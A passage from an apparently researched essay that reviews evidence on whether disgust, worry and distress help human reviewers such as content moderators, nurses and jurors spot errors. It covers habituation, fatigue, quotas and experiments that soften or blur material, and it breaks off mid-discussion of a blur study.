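Unlike the participants in these experiments, mock jurors have to decide a case. The psychologist Jessica Salerno used them to test how disgust affects verdicts. In *Seeing Red* (2017), she showed some participants only inoffensive photographs from a murder case, while others also saw gruesome photographs of the victim, in colour or in black and white. The case was a real Australian one in which a man was accused of murdering his wife, according to Fronteras Desk's *Research Studying Effects On Jurors Of Seeing Crime-Scene Photos In Color* (2017).

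Gruesome photographs of a victim show that somebody died violently, but they usually don't show who did it. Jurors who saw such photographs in colour were nevertheless 2.5 times as likely to convict as those who only heard the evidence described, according to ASU News' *ASU professor looks at impact of color photos in court trials* (2017). Salerno's analysis traced the increase to the disgust the photographs caused, and the effect was strongest in people who were more aware of their bodily sensations. Jurors who saw the same photographs in black and white were no more likely to convict than those who saw none, which matters for moderators who work in greyscale.

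So far, these results could mean only that disgusted jurors convict more readily. Salerno's second experiment, with 354 participants, suggests that they also become less sensitive to the defence evidence. She varied how strong that evidence was, and found that the colour photographs made verdicts depend less on it.

The effect may depend on how much gore people see. In an Arizona State University thesis, Bean found that long exposure to a single gruesome photograph increased disgust but didn't change verdicts, while seeing four different photographs led to more guilty verdicts than seeing none.

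Whether disgust misleads a moderator in this way depends on the rule. If the rule bans graphic gore, the moderator is disgusted by what they are looking for. But many rules make exceptions for news, education or medicine, and then the caption or the reporter's commentary is the equivalent of the defence evidence. Salerno's results suggest that a disgusted moderator may give that context too little weight and take down footage that should stay up.

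### Disgust that comes from somewhere else

A moderator might also carry disgust over from one video to the next. Psychologists have tested for this many times by disgusting people and then asking them to judge something unrelated. They have used bad smells, bitter drinks, filthy desks, and a revolting toilet scene from the film *Trainspotting*. Early experiments found that disgusted people judged wrongdoing more harshly, and some psychologists took this as evidence that emotion largely drives moral judgement.

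*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) combined 50 of these experiments, published and unpublished, with about 5,100 participants in total. On average, disgusted people's judgements were harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, a very small effect that accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in the judgements. The average effect was 0.17 in the published experiments and 0.03 in the unpublished ones. When Landy and Goodwin corrected for experiments that seemed to be missing from the published record, the effect disappeared (−0.01).

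They consider even 0.11 an upper bound, because many of the methods cause disapproval as well as disgust. Viewers may disapprove of the addict in *Trainspotting*, and people at a filthy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter who put them there. Smells and tastes had larger effects than pictures, which are what moderators mostly deal with. Imagining something disgusting had almost no effect.

Disgust at one video therefore probably has little effect on how a moderator judges the next, though anger may carry over more, as in the research that Heller cites. These findings also weaken Kass's case, since disgust looks much less like the source of people's moral judgements than those early experiments suggested. Landy and Goodwin describe further evidence from an experiment in which people judged whether somebody should commit incest to prevent a serious harm. Their answers were more closely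 related to their beliefs about which choice would do the least harm than to how disgusted they felt.

But Landy and Goodwin looked only at disgust from an unrelated source, while the signal argument is about disgust that the case itself causes. The two could easily affect judgement differently. In one failed experiment, participants put their arms into a disgusting goo, and the researchers suspected that people had blamed the goo for how they felt and so ignored the feeling when making their judgements. Salerno's jurors had no such reason to ignore their disgust, because it came from the evidence, just as a moderator's disgust comes from the video under review.

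Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined results from more than 72,000 people and found that easily disgusted people tend to judge moral wrongs more harshly, with a correlation of 0.23. This doesn't seem to reflect a special sensitivity to wrongdoing. The four studies in *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* support the view that proneness to many other feelings also predicts moral judgements, and that easily disgusted people are more extreme about non-moral matters too. A company that hired easily disgusted moderators would probably get more objections, but these results give no reason to expect the objections to be better.

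### Nurses' worry and doctors' gut feelings

The best evidence that a feeling can reveal errors comes from hospitals. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) reports that nurses often notice by intuition, rather than from routine measurements, that a patient is getting worse. The triggers it lists include changes in breathing, agitation and the patient's own sense of feeling unwell. They also include a nurse's conviction, without a rationale, that something is wrong, which is what unease means here.

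Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, asked nurses in four wards to rate their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift, and to update the rating if their worry changed. They collected ratings for 31,159 patient-shifts. Nurses identified 492 possible deteriorations, and reviewers who didn't know the ratings confirmed 380 of them, or 77%. On an average day a patient had a 0.15% risk of needing a transfer to intensive care. The risk was 2.6% for patients with a worry rating of 3 or 4, and 5.8% for those with a rating of 4.

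These are large increases. Worry predicted transfers better than most published warning scores based on vital signs do. But the nurses' worry also helped to cause the transfers it predicted. When a rating rose to 3 or 4, the nurse nearly always called a doctor or another clinician, who could then order the transfer. Early treatment may also have kept some patients out of intensive care, which would make the worry look less accurate than it was. The 77% figure is less affected by these problems, but it measures only how often worried nurses were right and doesn't show how many deteriorations nurses missed.

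Romero-Brufau and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't separate intuition from ordinary clinical reasoning. A nurse who rates a patient 4 because his oxygen level is dropping is relying on information that the monitor also shows, not on a feeling.

Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues (2025), in *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes*, examined 4,634 calls to an emergency team at a Brazilian hospital. Nurses made 27% of these calls out of worry alone, with no abnormal vital sign. Of those patients, 40% went to intensive care, compared with 50% of patients whose vital signs alone had led to the call. Gentil and colleagues suggest that worried nurses called early enough to prevent some transfers. The lower rate could also mean that worry raised more false alarms. The figures fit both explanations, but with 40% of these patients going to intensive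 care, the nurses' worry can hardly have been random.

A study of sick children comes closer to testing whether a feeling adds anything to reasoning. Ann Van den Bruel and colleagues from Oxford and Belgium followed 3,890 children seen in primary care, most of them with minor illnesses (University of Oxford, *Doctors' gut feeling should not be ignored*). The doctors recorded their clinical assessment and, separately, whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they were unsure why. Of the children assessed as not severely ill, six (0.2%) had a serious infection. Acting on gut feeling would have caught two of these six, but would also have raised 44 false alarms, according to Pulse, a magazine for British doctors.

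Of the 46 children who looked well on assessment but still worried the doctor, two (about 4%) were seriously ill, roughly twenty times the usual rate. The signal argument depends on this kind of feeling, one that catches what the reviewer's own reasoning has missed, but the result here rests on only those two cases.

Later studies are less encouraging. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018) reports data on 8,377 English children with coughs and respiratory infections. Clinicians had a gut feeling that something was wrong in 20% of cases. After the researchers adjusted for symptoms and other factors, the feeling no longer predicted which children would go into hospital or come back sicker. It did predict which children got antibiotics or a referral. The feeling influenced decisions without adding detectable information,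 although treatment may have kept some of the children who worried clinicians out of hospital.

Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues studied 162 feverish children at an emergency department in Riga (*Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, 2019). Doctors had a gut feeling that something was wrong with half of the children who had serious bacterial infections and 16% of the others. If unease were as accurate in the 10,000 invented decisions, it would arise about 1,670 times, and 3% of those decisions would be wrong. In 21 of the 23 cases where the gut feeling was right, the doctor had also noted a recognised danger sign, such as drowsiness or trouble breathing, so a checklist might have caught nearly all of them.

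Feeling calm was more informative in Riga. Doctors felt reassured about 46 children, and only two of those had a serious bacterial infection.

### A warning system built on nurses' behaviour

A hospital can make use of nurses' worry without asking them how they feel, because worried nurses check on a patient more often and those checks appear in its records. A research team led from Columbia University used this to build CONCERN, a warning system that calculates an hourly risk score from nursing records, including how often and at what times nurses assess a patient. The whole care team can see the score. Nurses' written comments often contain the same concerns, but colleagues rarely look at them, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*.

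In a year-long trial, the researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use CONCERN or continue usual care. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients in the CONCERN units died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death per 250 patients. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* (2025) reports that patients in the CONCERN units also went home more than half a day earlier on average and were about 25% more likely to be transferred to intensive care. The extra transfers suggest that the score led colleagues to act on concerns they would otherwise have missed or put off.

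This is the strongest evidence in the section, because it comes from a randomised trial that measured deaths rather than opinions. It shows that passing on signs of nurses' concern can save lives. It can't show how much of that concern was a feeling, because a nurse may check a patient more often out of vague unease, because of a known risk or on a doctor's instructions, and CONCERN would record much the same behaviour.

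A newer analysis does address whether nurses' behaviour contains information that vital signs lack. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, used records of about 63,000 intensive-care admissions to predict which patients would die or have a cardiac arrest. Of the patients flagged by a standard score based on vital signs, 12% died or had an arrest. The figure was 19% for a model that used only how often nurses had recorded observations, and 26% for a model that used both kinds of information. The combined model also caught slightly more of the patients who died or had an arrest, at 28% against 24% for vital signs alone and 23% for nurses' behaviour alone. The two sources partly complement each other, as reasoning and distress did in the invented model with sensitivities of 2 and 1.

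### Nurses and moderators

A nurse's worry and a moderator's distress can both arise before the person can explain them, and both can make somebody look again. Brady gives emotions this role, and CONCERN works by detecting that second look.

But a nurse's worry and a moderator's disgust are usually about different things. The nurse worries that a patient is about to get worse, which is what the hospital wants to know. The moderator is disgusted by what is on the screen, while the company wants to know whether it breaks a rule. Wards are full of blood, vomit and open wounds, and a nurse's worry would be little use as a warning if these set it off. The medical evidence therefore supports treating unease about whether a decision is right as a warning, much more than it supports treating horror at the material as one. A moderator can feel that unease without any horror, for example when a pleasant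 video of a child seems somehow wrong.

Nurses also get to know a patient over one or more shifts, so they can notice that he is paler or quieter than yesterday. A moderator watching a stranger in a video usually has no such baseline.

The biggest difference is feedback. Romero-Brufau and colleagues note that people learn to recognise patterns through repeated observation and quick, consistent feedback, and that nurses get both. Nurses' patients recover or get worse within hours. Reviewers confirmed 79% of the deteriorations identified by nurses with more than a year's experience, compared with 68% for newer nurses. In Riga, qualified paediatricians' gut feelings were about twice as informative as trainees'. Even in medicine, these conditions can weaken. Van den Bruel points out that vaccination has made serious childhood infections so rare that doctors now have less experience of them.

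A moderator who leaves a video up may never hear what happened to the person in it, and one who removes it may learn at most whether a colleague agreed. Years of such work can make moderators faster and more confident without making their unease more accurate. A targeting officer may get even worse feedback, because if nobody investigates who died in a strike, a mistaken one can be recorded as a success, and the officer will learn to feel calm about similar files.

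## What do repeated exposure and fatigue do to reviewers' judgement?

A moderator who gets little feedback may never learn to feel uneasy about the right cases, and repeated exposure could make this worse. After watching ten thousand violent videos, a moderator may react less to the next one (*habituation*), or may be too unwell or tired to judge it properly.

### Diagnoses and self-reports

Stockwell's *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (2024) reports that 144 of the 185 moderators involved in a lawsuit in Kenya against Meta and its contractor Samasource volunteered for a psychological assessment. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, classed 81% of the 144 as having severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). In his affidavit, quoted in The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, he described many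 of them as still in a precarious emotional state about a year after they stopped moderating.

A psychiatrist made these diagnoses, but the people assessed were suing over their injuries and had volunteered for assessment, so the results don't give a rate for moderators in general. If the diagnoses are correct, at least 63% of the claimants had severe PTSD, even if none of those who weren't assessed had it.

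Surveys reach moderators who aren't plaintiffs in lawsuits, but most rely on self-report. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) used questionnaires with 166 moderators in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, and both questionnaires and diagnostic interviews with 19 moderators around Seattle. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 134 current and former moderators from 12 African countries, recruited through online groups.

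The psychologist Ruth Spence has led similar surveys at Middlesex University. One covered 167 moderators, mostly in Europe, and another, with Jeffrey DeMarco, covered 160 workers at one international company (Middlesex University, *New MDX study reveals impact of moderating harmful online content*, 2025).

| Moderators | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 144 claimants in Kenya | Psychiatrist's assessment | 81% severe PTSD |
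| 19 in the United States | Diagnostic interview | 5% PTSD, 16% a mood disorder |
| The same 19 | Questionnaire | 26% probable PTSD, 42% probable depression |
| 166 in four countries | Questionnaire | 26% probable PTSD, 48% probable depression |
| 167, mostly in Europe | Questionnaire | 53% general symptoms at a clinical level |
| 160 at one company | Questionnaire | Just over 25% moderate to severe general symptoms |
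| 134 in Africa | Questionnaire | 55% moderate-to-severe or severe general symptoms |

In Seattle, five of the 19 moderators scored high enough on the questionnaire for probable PTSD, but the interviewers diagnosed PTSD in only one. The sample is too small to work out how far other surveys overstate the rate, but the gap is a good reason not to read "probable PTSD" as a diagnosis. In the interviews, the moderators still had more severe PTSD symptoms than a comparison group of 26 technical-support workers and labellers of ordinary material. Three moderators had a current mood disorder, compared with none of the comparison group. Gauthier and colleagues didn't test the moderators before they started the job, so some of the difference may have existed already.

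The African moderators' average score for general symptoms was about twice that of Spence and DeMarco's sample. Some of this difference probably has little to do with the videos. Many of the moderators Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed had moved abroad for the job and were living on expired work permits. One said his heart failed whenever he saw a police officer. The questionnaire measures how people have felt over the past week, whatever the cause, so a high score doesn't show that a moderator is reacting strongly to the material.

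The evidence on data labellers is thinner. Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) draws on interviews with 113 labellers and moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines, and reports PTSD and substance dependency among them. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* cites an Equidem survey in which 76 workers described 60 incidents of psychological harm, including anxiety and depression. These accounts establish that the harm happens, but not how common it is. In a UNI Global Union survey, published in *The People Behind the Screens*, 81% of 206 moderators said their employer needed to do more for their mental health, but this figure doesn't measure illness.

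More exposure doesn't always go with more harm. Gauthier and colleagues found that hours per day spent on distressing material didn't predict PTSD or depression. But most of their moderators spent about four hours a day or less on it, so we can't extend the finding to people who review it for a whole shift. Abdelkadir and colleagues found worse symptoms among those who saw harmful content more often.

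### Watching and deciding

Moderators have to look closely at a video and work out what it means, which might make them remember it more strongly. If so, letting software make the decision would help them even if they still had to watch. Psychologists tested this in three experiments, published through Flinders University in Australia as *The role of decision making in the negative impact of content moderation* (2026).

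In the first experiment, 222 people looked at negative images. Some judged what the images showed, and others judged how they were composed. Those who judged the content had fewer and less intense unwanted memories of the images afterwards. A second experiment, with 225 people, found no difference. In the third, 221 people either judged the content or just looked, and the mood of those who just looked got worse.

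So deciding about the content didn't add to the harm of seeing it, and may have slightly protected people. A company that lets software decide but keeps moderators watching the content probably won't spare them much harm. But the experiments varied only the kind of decision, so they don't rule out harm from the quotas and penalties that come with decisions at work.

Picturing bulletproof glass in front of the screen, as some guides for journalists advise, may not protect reviewers either. In *No evidence of protection*, McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026) tested this technique with 202 people in a simulated moderation task, and it reduced neither their unwanted memories nor their anxiety.

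### Going numb

Many moderators told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) that they had gone numb to disturbing images once the initial horror wore off. A moderator in Türkiye told UNI Global Union that watching someone eat and watching someone cut their own arms now felt the same. Another said some videos had made them numb while others gave them nightmares, so numbness and psychological harm can evidently exist in the same person.

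How much this matters for finding errors depends on which reactions fade. The invented reviewer described earlier caught 84 of 100 wrong cases and raised 143 false alarms among 900 acceptable ones. If every case now upsets this reviewer less by the same amount (*b* falls from 0 to −0.5), the reviewer catches 69 wrong cases and raises 60 false alarms, but could restore the earlier results by objecting in response to weaker feelings.

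Suppose instead that the extra reaction to wrongness halves (*a* falls from 2 to 1). The reviewer catches only 50 and still raises 143 false alarms. If the reviewer objected in response to weaker feelings, they would catch 69 but raise 278 false alarms. No threshold will restore the old performance, because sensitivity has fallen.

Habituation could also help. If much of the reviewer's reaction was to gore irrelevant to the rules, losing that reaction would remove noise. If *σ* fell from 1 to 0.8, the reviewer would catch 89 wrong cases with only 95 false alarms. This is plausible because experienced nurses see blood every day, yet more of their worries about patients prove justified than newer nurses' do. Salerno's mock jurors also gave more weight to the defence evidence when they didn't see gruesome photographs in colour.

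Research on hate speech suggests that the useful part of the reaction can fade too. Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski (2018), in *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization*, ran two nationwide surveys in Poland, of 1,007 and 682 people. Those who came across hate speech more often were less bothered by it and more prejudiced against its targets. The surveys can't show which came first, since prejudiced people may spend more time where hate speech is common. But in an experiment with 76 people, those who were repeatedly exposed to hateful comments then found hate speech less offensive and showed more prejudice than a control group did.

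In *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms of the ability to understand others' pain* (Pluta et al., 2023), 30 young Polish adults read either hateful comments about migrants or neutral ones, then had their brains scanned during stories about people in pain. Those who had read the hateful comments showed less activity in a region associated with taking another person's perspective. The reduction appeared whether the person in pain was Arab or Polish, so it wasn't limited to the group the comments attacked. This is a small study of brain activity, and the participants weren't moderating content. Still, if the result holds up, an hour of reading racist comments could dull a moderator's reaction to a bullying video that comes next.

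### Familiar wrongs seem less wrong

Daniel Effron tested repetition more directly in *The moral repetition effect* (2022), which reports seven experiments with 3,301 people. Participants read short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as business misconduct or the sharing of fake news, and later judged this behaviour along with new examples. They rated the behaviour they had already read about as less unethical and less deserving of punishment. Repetition made the descriptions less upsetting, and people who were less upset judged less harshly.

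Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, tested this outside the laboratory. They sent 607 Americans text messages with headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. After 15 days, participants rated the wrongdoing in the headlines they had received as less unethical than wrongdoing they hadn't read about. More repetitions generally made them more lenient.

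These experiments are an imperfect fit for moderation because they repeated the same description, while a moderator mostly sees different videos of the same kind. But moderators do see the same clip again when it goes viral, and some told UNI Global Union that after a wrong decision they had to rewatch the video until they got it right. If Effron's effect applies, each viewing makes the content seem a little less bad, so rewatching could make it harder for moderators to recognise what they are being trained to catch.

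Effron also found that repetition no longer made participants more lenient when he told them to base their judgements on reason rather than emotion. A moderator who applies a detailed written policy may therefore be fairly safe from the effect. This is good for accuracy but a problem for the signal argument, because the remedy is to ignore the feeling that was supposed to help. The remedy also offers little help with wrongs that no rule yet describes.

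### Taking on the views under review

Repeated exposure can change what reviewers believe as well as how they feel. For *Revealed* (2019), the Guardian interviewed current and former Facebook moderators in Berlin, who said the volume of hate speech and fake news had pushed colleagues towards the far right. They said others had become "addicted" to graphic content and collected ever more extreme examples. That year, Casey Newton reported in *The Trauma Floor* that moderators in Phoenix had come to believe conspiracy theories from the posts they reviewed, and that one doubted parts of the history of the Holocaust.

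Stories like these can't show how often people change their minds this way, or whether the same people would have done so in another job. But an experiment by Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, supports the basic idea. The participants were 199 employees of a moderation company, mostly in India and the Philippines, and seeing false claims at work raised their later belief in those claims by about 7%. Pillai and colleagues similarly found that repeating their headlines made invented wrongdoing seem more believable.

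A moderator who comes to believe a false claim loses the unease that might have led them to check it. Lin and colleagues found that asking people to judge each claim's accuracy when they first saw it removed the effect of repetition on belief. Many moderation tasks don't require this judgement. A moderator deciding whether a post is harassment, for example, doesn't need to consider whether its claims about vaccines are true.

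### When bad cases become rare

Software increasingly removes the obvious cases before a moderator sees them, so reviewers may see fewer bad ones. *Global Safety Rules Aim to Protect AI’s Most Traumatized Workers* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that Telus, a contractor that moderates TikTok videos, estimated that disturbing material was less than 5% of what its moderators review. Less exposure might slow habituation, but people's judgements can also change when bad cases are rare.

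In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari and colleagues showed people hundreds of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked them which were blue. When blue dots became rarer, participants started to call some purple dots blue. The same shift occurred when threatening faces or unethical study proposals became rarer. People rejected ambiguous proposals that they would have accepted earlier. Neither warning participants about the effect nor paying them to stay consistent stopped it in the dot experiments.

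By this account, moderators who see fewer bad videos will start objecting to milder ones. But research on searching for objects in pictures suggests that they will miss more of the bad ones. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Feedback may explain the difference. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot task with and without telling people after each answer whether it was right. As blue dots became rarer, people counted more shades as blue when they got no feedback, but became more reluctant to call a dot blue when they did.

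Moderators who rarely learn how a case turned out are more like the people who got no feedback, so they may become stricter as software removes the worst material. Moderators whose employers check many of their decisions may become more lenient. No one seems to have tested either prediction on moderators. In both cases, the main change is in the reviewers' threshold for objecting. A company whose reviewers object more often after automation therefore can't conclude that they have become better at finding errors or that users are behaving worse.

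### Accuracy over a shift

Judgement can decline within a shift as well as over days or years. The classic demonstration is Norman Mackworth's *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948). Participants watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in regular steps and had to report its occasional double steps. They missed roughly 15% of these in the first half-hour and over 25% after that.

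McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared how 99 young adults performed at the beginning and end of a similar task. By the end, participants needed stronger evidence before they reported a signal, were worse at telling signals from non-signals, and more often seemed not to be paying attention. A manager could offset the first change by telling tired reviewers to object more readily, but this wouldn't help with the other two.

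But moderation is more like reading mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer, than watching a clock, because the items keep changing and each one needs an answer. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) ran a trial in England covering nearly 1.2 million women, and found no sign that readers detected fewer cancers as they worked through a batch.

No published study seems to measure how moderators' or data labellers' accuracy changes from hour to hour during a shift. Middlesex University's *Invisible risks* warns that burnout and secondary trauma can lower the standard of moderators' work, but notes a lack of primary research on their wellbeing and productivity. Most of the evidence is about speed. Moderators in India assess about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), or one every 19 seconds if they take no breaks.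 They often choose the quickest items to assess, which can leave harmful posts up and take harmless ones down.

A moderator in Tunisia told UNI Global Union that daily targets had more than doubled in a year and that moderators had to play videos at double or triple speed. Some moderators said productivity bonuses made up as much as half of their pay. The problem extends beyond social media. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers, whose jobs include labelling data and rating AI output. Among those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half said the estimate was often too short for them to do the task accurately.

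Quotas like these may damage the signal more than numbness does. Even if unease directs attention, as Brady argues, a reviewer with 19 seconds to judge a video can feel that it is wrong but have no time to find out why. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026) describes a moderator from Tigray, in Ethiopia, who had to judge ambiguous posts about the war there. He knew the region and had good reason to care, but the system required him to decide instantly whether a post was hate speech or news, and the hard cases lowered his scores and his bonus.

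### Can fatigue warn a manager?

A manager could treat fatigue as a sign that reviewers have too much to do. Gauthier and colleagues suggest watching for slower responses or lower efficiency as signs that a moderator needs a break, or asking moderators during the shift how they feel. They add that employers shouldn't be able to link the answers to individuals.

Slowness is an imperfect warning of fatigue for two reasons. First, unease can also slow people down, so a manager who treats every slow decision as fatigue will sometimes interrupt a reviewer who has noticed something. The pattern should help distinguish the two, since a tired reviewer is likely to slow down on easy and hard cases alike, while an uneasy one slows down on particular cases. Second, people whose pay depends on speed will try to hide their fatigue. They may skip breaks and guess, so their fatigue won't show in the number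 of items they review per hour.

Errors are harder to hide, so a company could test for fatigue by mixing videos with known correct answers into the queue at random times and comparing recall and false alarms in the first and last hours of a shift. If reviewers miss more when tired, the company can shorten shifts. The test would also provide the missing evidence on accuracy, and it would cost little because companies already score their moderators' decisions.

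Managers who ask only current staff about their health will probably underestimate the damage. Among the TikTok moderators surveyed by Abdelkadir and colleagues, 32% of current moderators had moderate-to-severe or severe symptoms, compared with 47% of former moderators. The worst affected may have left. Another possible explanation is that losing the job made people worse, since former moderators without other work had more severe symptoms. Staff who stay may also have gone numb, which managers can mistake for coping.

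### How long could a useful reaction last?

If the Telus estimate is about right and a moderator reviews 1,500 items a shift, they see up to 75 disturbing items a day, or roughly 17,000 in a year of 230 shifts. No experiment on habituation involves nearly this much exposure. Soral and colleagues changed people's reactions with a short exposure, and Pillai and colleagues did so in 15 days with a few headlines. A reasonable guess is that the reaction to common kinds of gore and abuse weakens within weeks of full-time work, though it may last much longer for material that is unusual or resembles the moderator's own life.

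Moderators can keep suffering from the work after they lose the reactions that help them judge it. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed 166 moderators who had done the work for at least three months. On average, these moderators had 13 unwanted memories of it in two weeks. A memory that returns at home comes too late to help with the decision. The moderator in Türkiye who was numb to some videos and had nightmares about others may be an example of what years of this work can do. If that is common, employers can't justify the suffering of long-serving moderators by saying it helps them catch errors.

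Testing this would require following new moderators from their first week and measuring how they react to each item and whether they judge it correctly. No published study appears to have done this. The health surveys don't measure accuracy, and the experiments on repetition mostly use people who have never moderated content. Red-teamers and targeting officers review different material, and little evidence would support even a rough estimate in weeks for them.

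## Do reviewers judge differently when the material is softened?

Repeated exposure dulls a moderator's reactions slowly, while shielding is supposed to soften them immediately. If distress helps reviewers find errors, shielded reviewers should make more of them.

Testing this is difficult because shielding methods such as blurring make material less upsetting but also hide detail. If people make more mistakes with blurred photographs, the cause could be the missing detail rather than the reduced distress. If they make no more mistakes, this counts against the signal argument only if the blurring actually reduced their distress.

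### Rewriting hateful comments

In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested software that softens hateful comments before a moderator reads them. It can cover the name of the group under attack with a grey block and replace insults with milder phrases written by a language model. In one comment from the study, which blamed women for Korea's "downfall", the software covered the word "women" and changed "downfall" to "embarrassing moment".

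The participants were 80 Korean speakers, 11 of whom had moderated online communities. They played moderators at a fictional news site and read 100 real comments, half of them hateful. For each comment, they rated the severity of the hate from 1 to 5 and decided whether to keep or delete it. A control group of 20 saw the original wording. Three other groups of 20 saw covered targets, paraphrased insults, or both with the originals one click away. The software also marked or rephrased words in the acceptable comments, so participants couldn't identify the hateful ones from the markings alone.

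Park and colleagues report accuracy and recall but not false alarms. Because half of the comments were hateful, the number of false alarms can be calculated from the other two figures. The control group, for example, was right about 79 comments on average and deleted 31 of the 50 hateful ones, so it must have kept 48 of the 50 acceptable comments and wrongly deleted two.

| Group | Average severity rating of hateful comments | Hateful comments deleted (of 50) | Acceptable comments deleted (of 50) | Minutes taken |
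|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 3.94 | 31 | 2 | 18 |
| Targets covered | 3.56 | 27 | 2 | 18 |
| Insults paraphrased | 3.66 | 33.5 | 3.5 | 26 |
| Both, with originals on click | 3.58 | 35.5 | 6.5 | 25 |

All three groups that saw softened material rated the hateful comments as significantly less severe than the control group did. But accuracy was between 75% and 80% in every group, and neither accuracy nor recall differed significantly between groups.

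Park and colleagues point out that recall was slightly higher in the two groups that read paraphrases, but the false alarms make this less impressive. Compared with the control group, people who could click to see the originals caught four or five more hateful comments and wrongly deleted four or five more acceptable ones. If the difference is real, they seem to have been more willing to delete comments but no better at telling hateful ones from acceptable ones.

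The groups were also too small, given how much people varied, to show that softening is safe. In the control group alone, one person deleted 5% of the hateful comments and another deleted 98%. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of paraphrasing on recall runs from a loss of 12 percentage points to a gain of 22. For covering the target, it runs from a loss of 27 points to a gain of 11.

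### Why milder ratings didn't lead to fewer deletions

People found the softened comments less hateful but deleted about as many, possibly because a comment only has to pass a certain threshold to be deleted. If most hateful comments were far above that threshold, they could become somewhat milder and still be above it.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the control group kept 38% of the hateful comments, so many of them must have been close to the threshold for deletion. Suppose perceived severity is normally distributed around each group's average with a standard deviation of one point, and everyone deletes comments above the same level of severity. The paraphrasing group's lower average, 3.66 rather than 3.94, would then reduce deletions from 62% of hateful comments to about 51%, but this group actually deleted 67%.

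The participants probably compensated for the softening. They knew the software had toned the comments down, and several said in interviews that they could guess the original. One pointed out that "a person with foggy mind" leaves little doubt about the original insult. Another often imagined the worst version of a comment and deleted it on that basis. A reviewer can rate the severity of the words on the screen, but deciding whether to delete a comment depends on what the commenter meant.

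Guessing worked less well when the offence was in a single word. The software sometimes hid slurs such as "Feminazi" behind a grey block or a neutral term. When people in the covering and paraphrasing groups reviewed their decisions, they wanted to delete some comments they had kept, often ones containing slurs. These mistakes came from missing information, and more distress would not have prevented them. Clicking to see the original wording solved the problem for those who did it, but one participant found it less stressful not to look and revealed the insults only twice.

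Guessing also took time. People who read paraphrases spent about 16 seconds on each comment, while the control group spent about 11. At that ratio, a moderator who now reviews 1,500 items per shift would review about 1,040. If an employer introduced paraphrasing but kept the old quota, moderators would have no time for the guesswork that seems to have kept these participants accurate.

The extra time may be one reason softening the material didn't make reviewers feel better on average. On a scale from −24 to 24, average mood fell from 12 to 2 in the control group and from about 10 to about 0 in both groups that read paraphrases. Fatigue rose in every group, with no significant differences between them. Yet 75% of the paraphrasing group agreed that the paraphrases had protected their mental well-being.

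Some of them may have meant protection from the opinions in the comments. A participant in the control group began to wonder whether some of the baseball players under attack had done something wrong, while people in the softened groups said they felt more distant from the commenters' views. Moderators come to believe some of the false claims they review, so that distance could be a benefit. But Park and colleagues didn't measure anyone's beliefs.

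According to the mood scores, the software didn't measurably reduce reviewers' bad feelings, so the steady accuracy can't show that they decide equally well without those feelings. It does suggest that they can often recognise hate speech without reading the worst words.

### Blurred, grey and redrawn pictures

The best evidence from working moderators comes from a Google study, *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019), which tested softened images in a live review queue. Moderators worked with unaltered images for two weeks and then with softened ones for another two. Greyscale raised positive mood among the 76 people who tried it, and they still flagged the most violent and extreme images effectively. They could switch back to colour when they needed to. Blurring annoyed the 37 people who tried it and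 lowered their positive mood, even though they could hover over an image to see the original.

Neither treatment changed negative moods, which are closer to what distress means here. Everyone also saw the unaltered images first, so the moderators could guess that the greyscale was supposed to help. Still, greyscale didn't obviously worsen real decisions by working moderators. It might even help with some cases, since gruesome photographs didn't sway Salerno's mock jurors when shown in black and white.

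*Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) tested whether blur works better when reviewers can adjust it. Online workers each sorted nine images into categories such as nudity, graphic content and safe. Some saw the images unblurred, some saw them with a fixed blur, and others could remove the blur with a slider, by clicking on small areas or by hovering over them.

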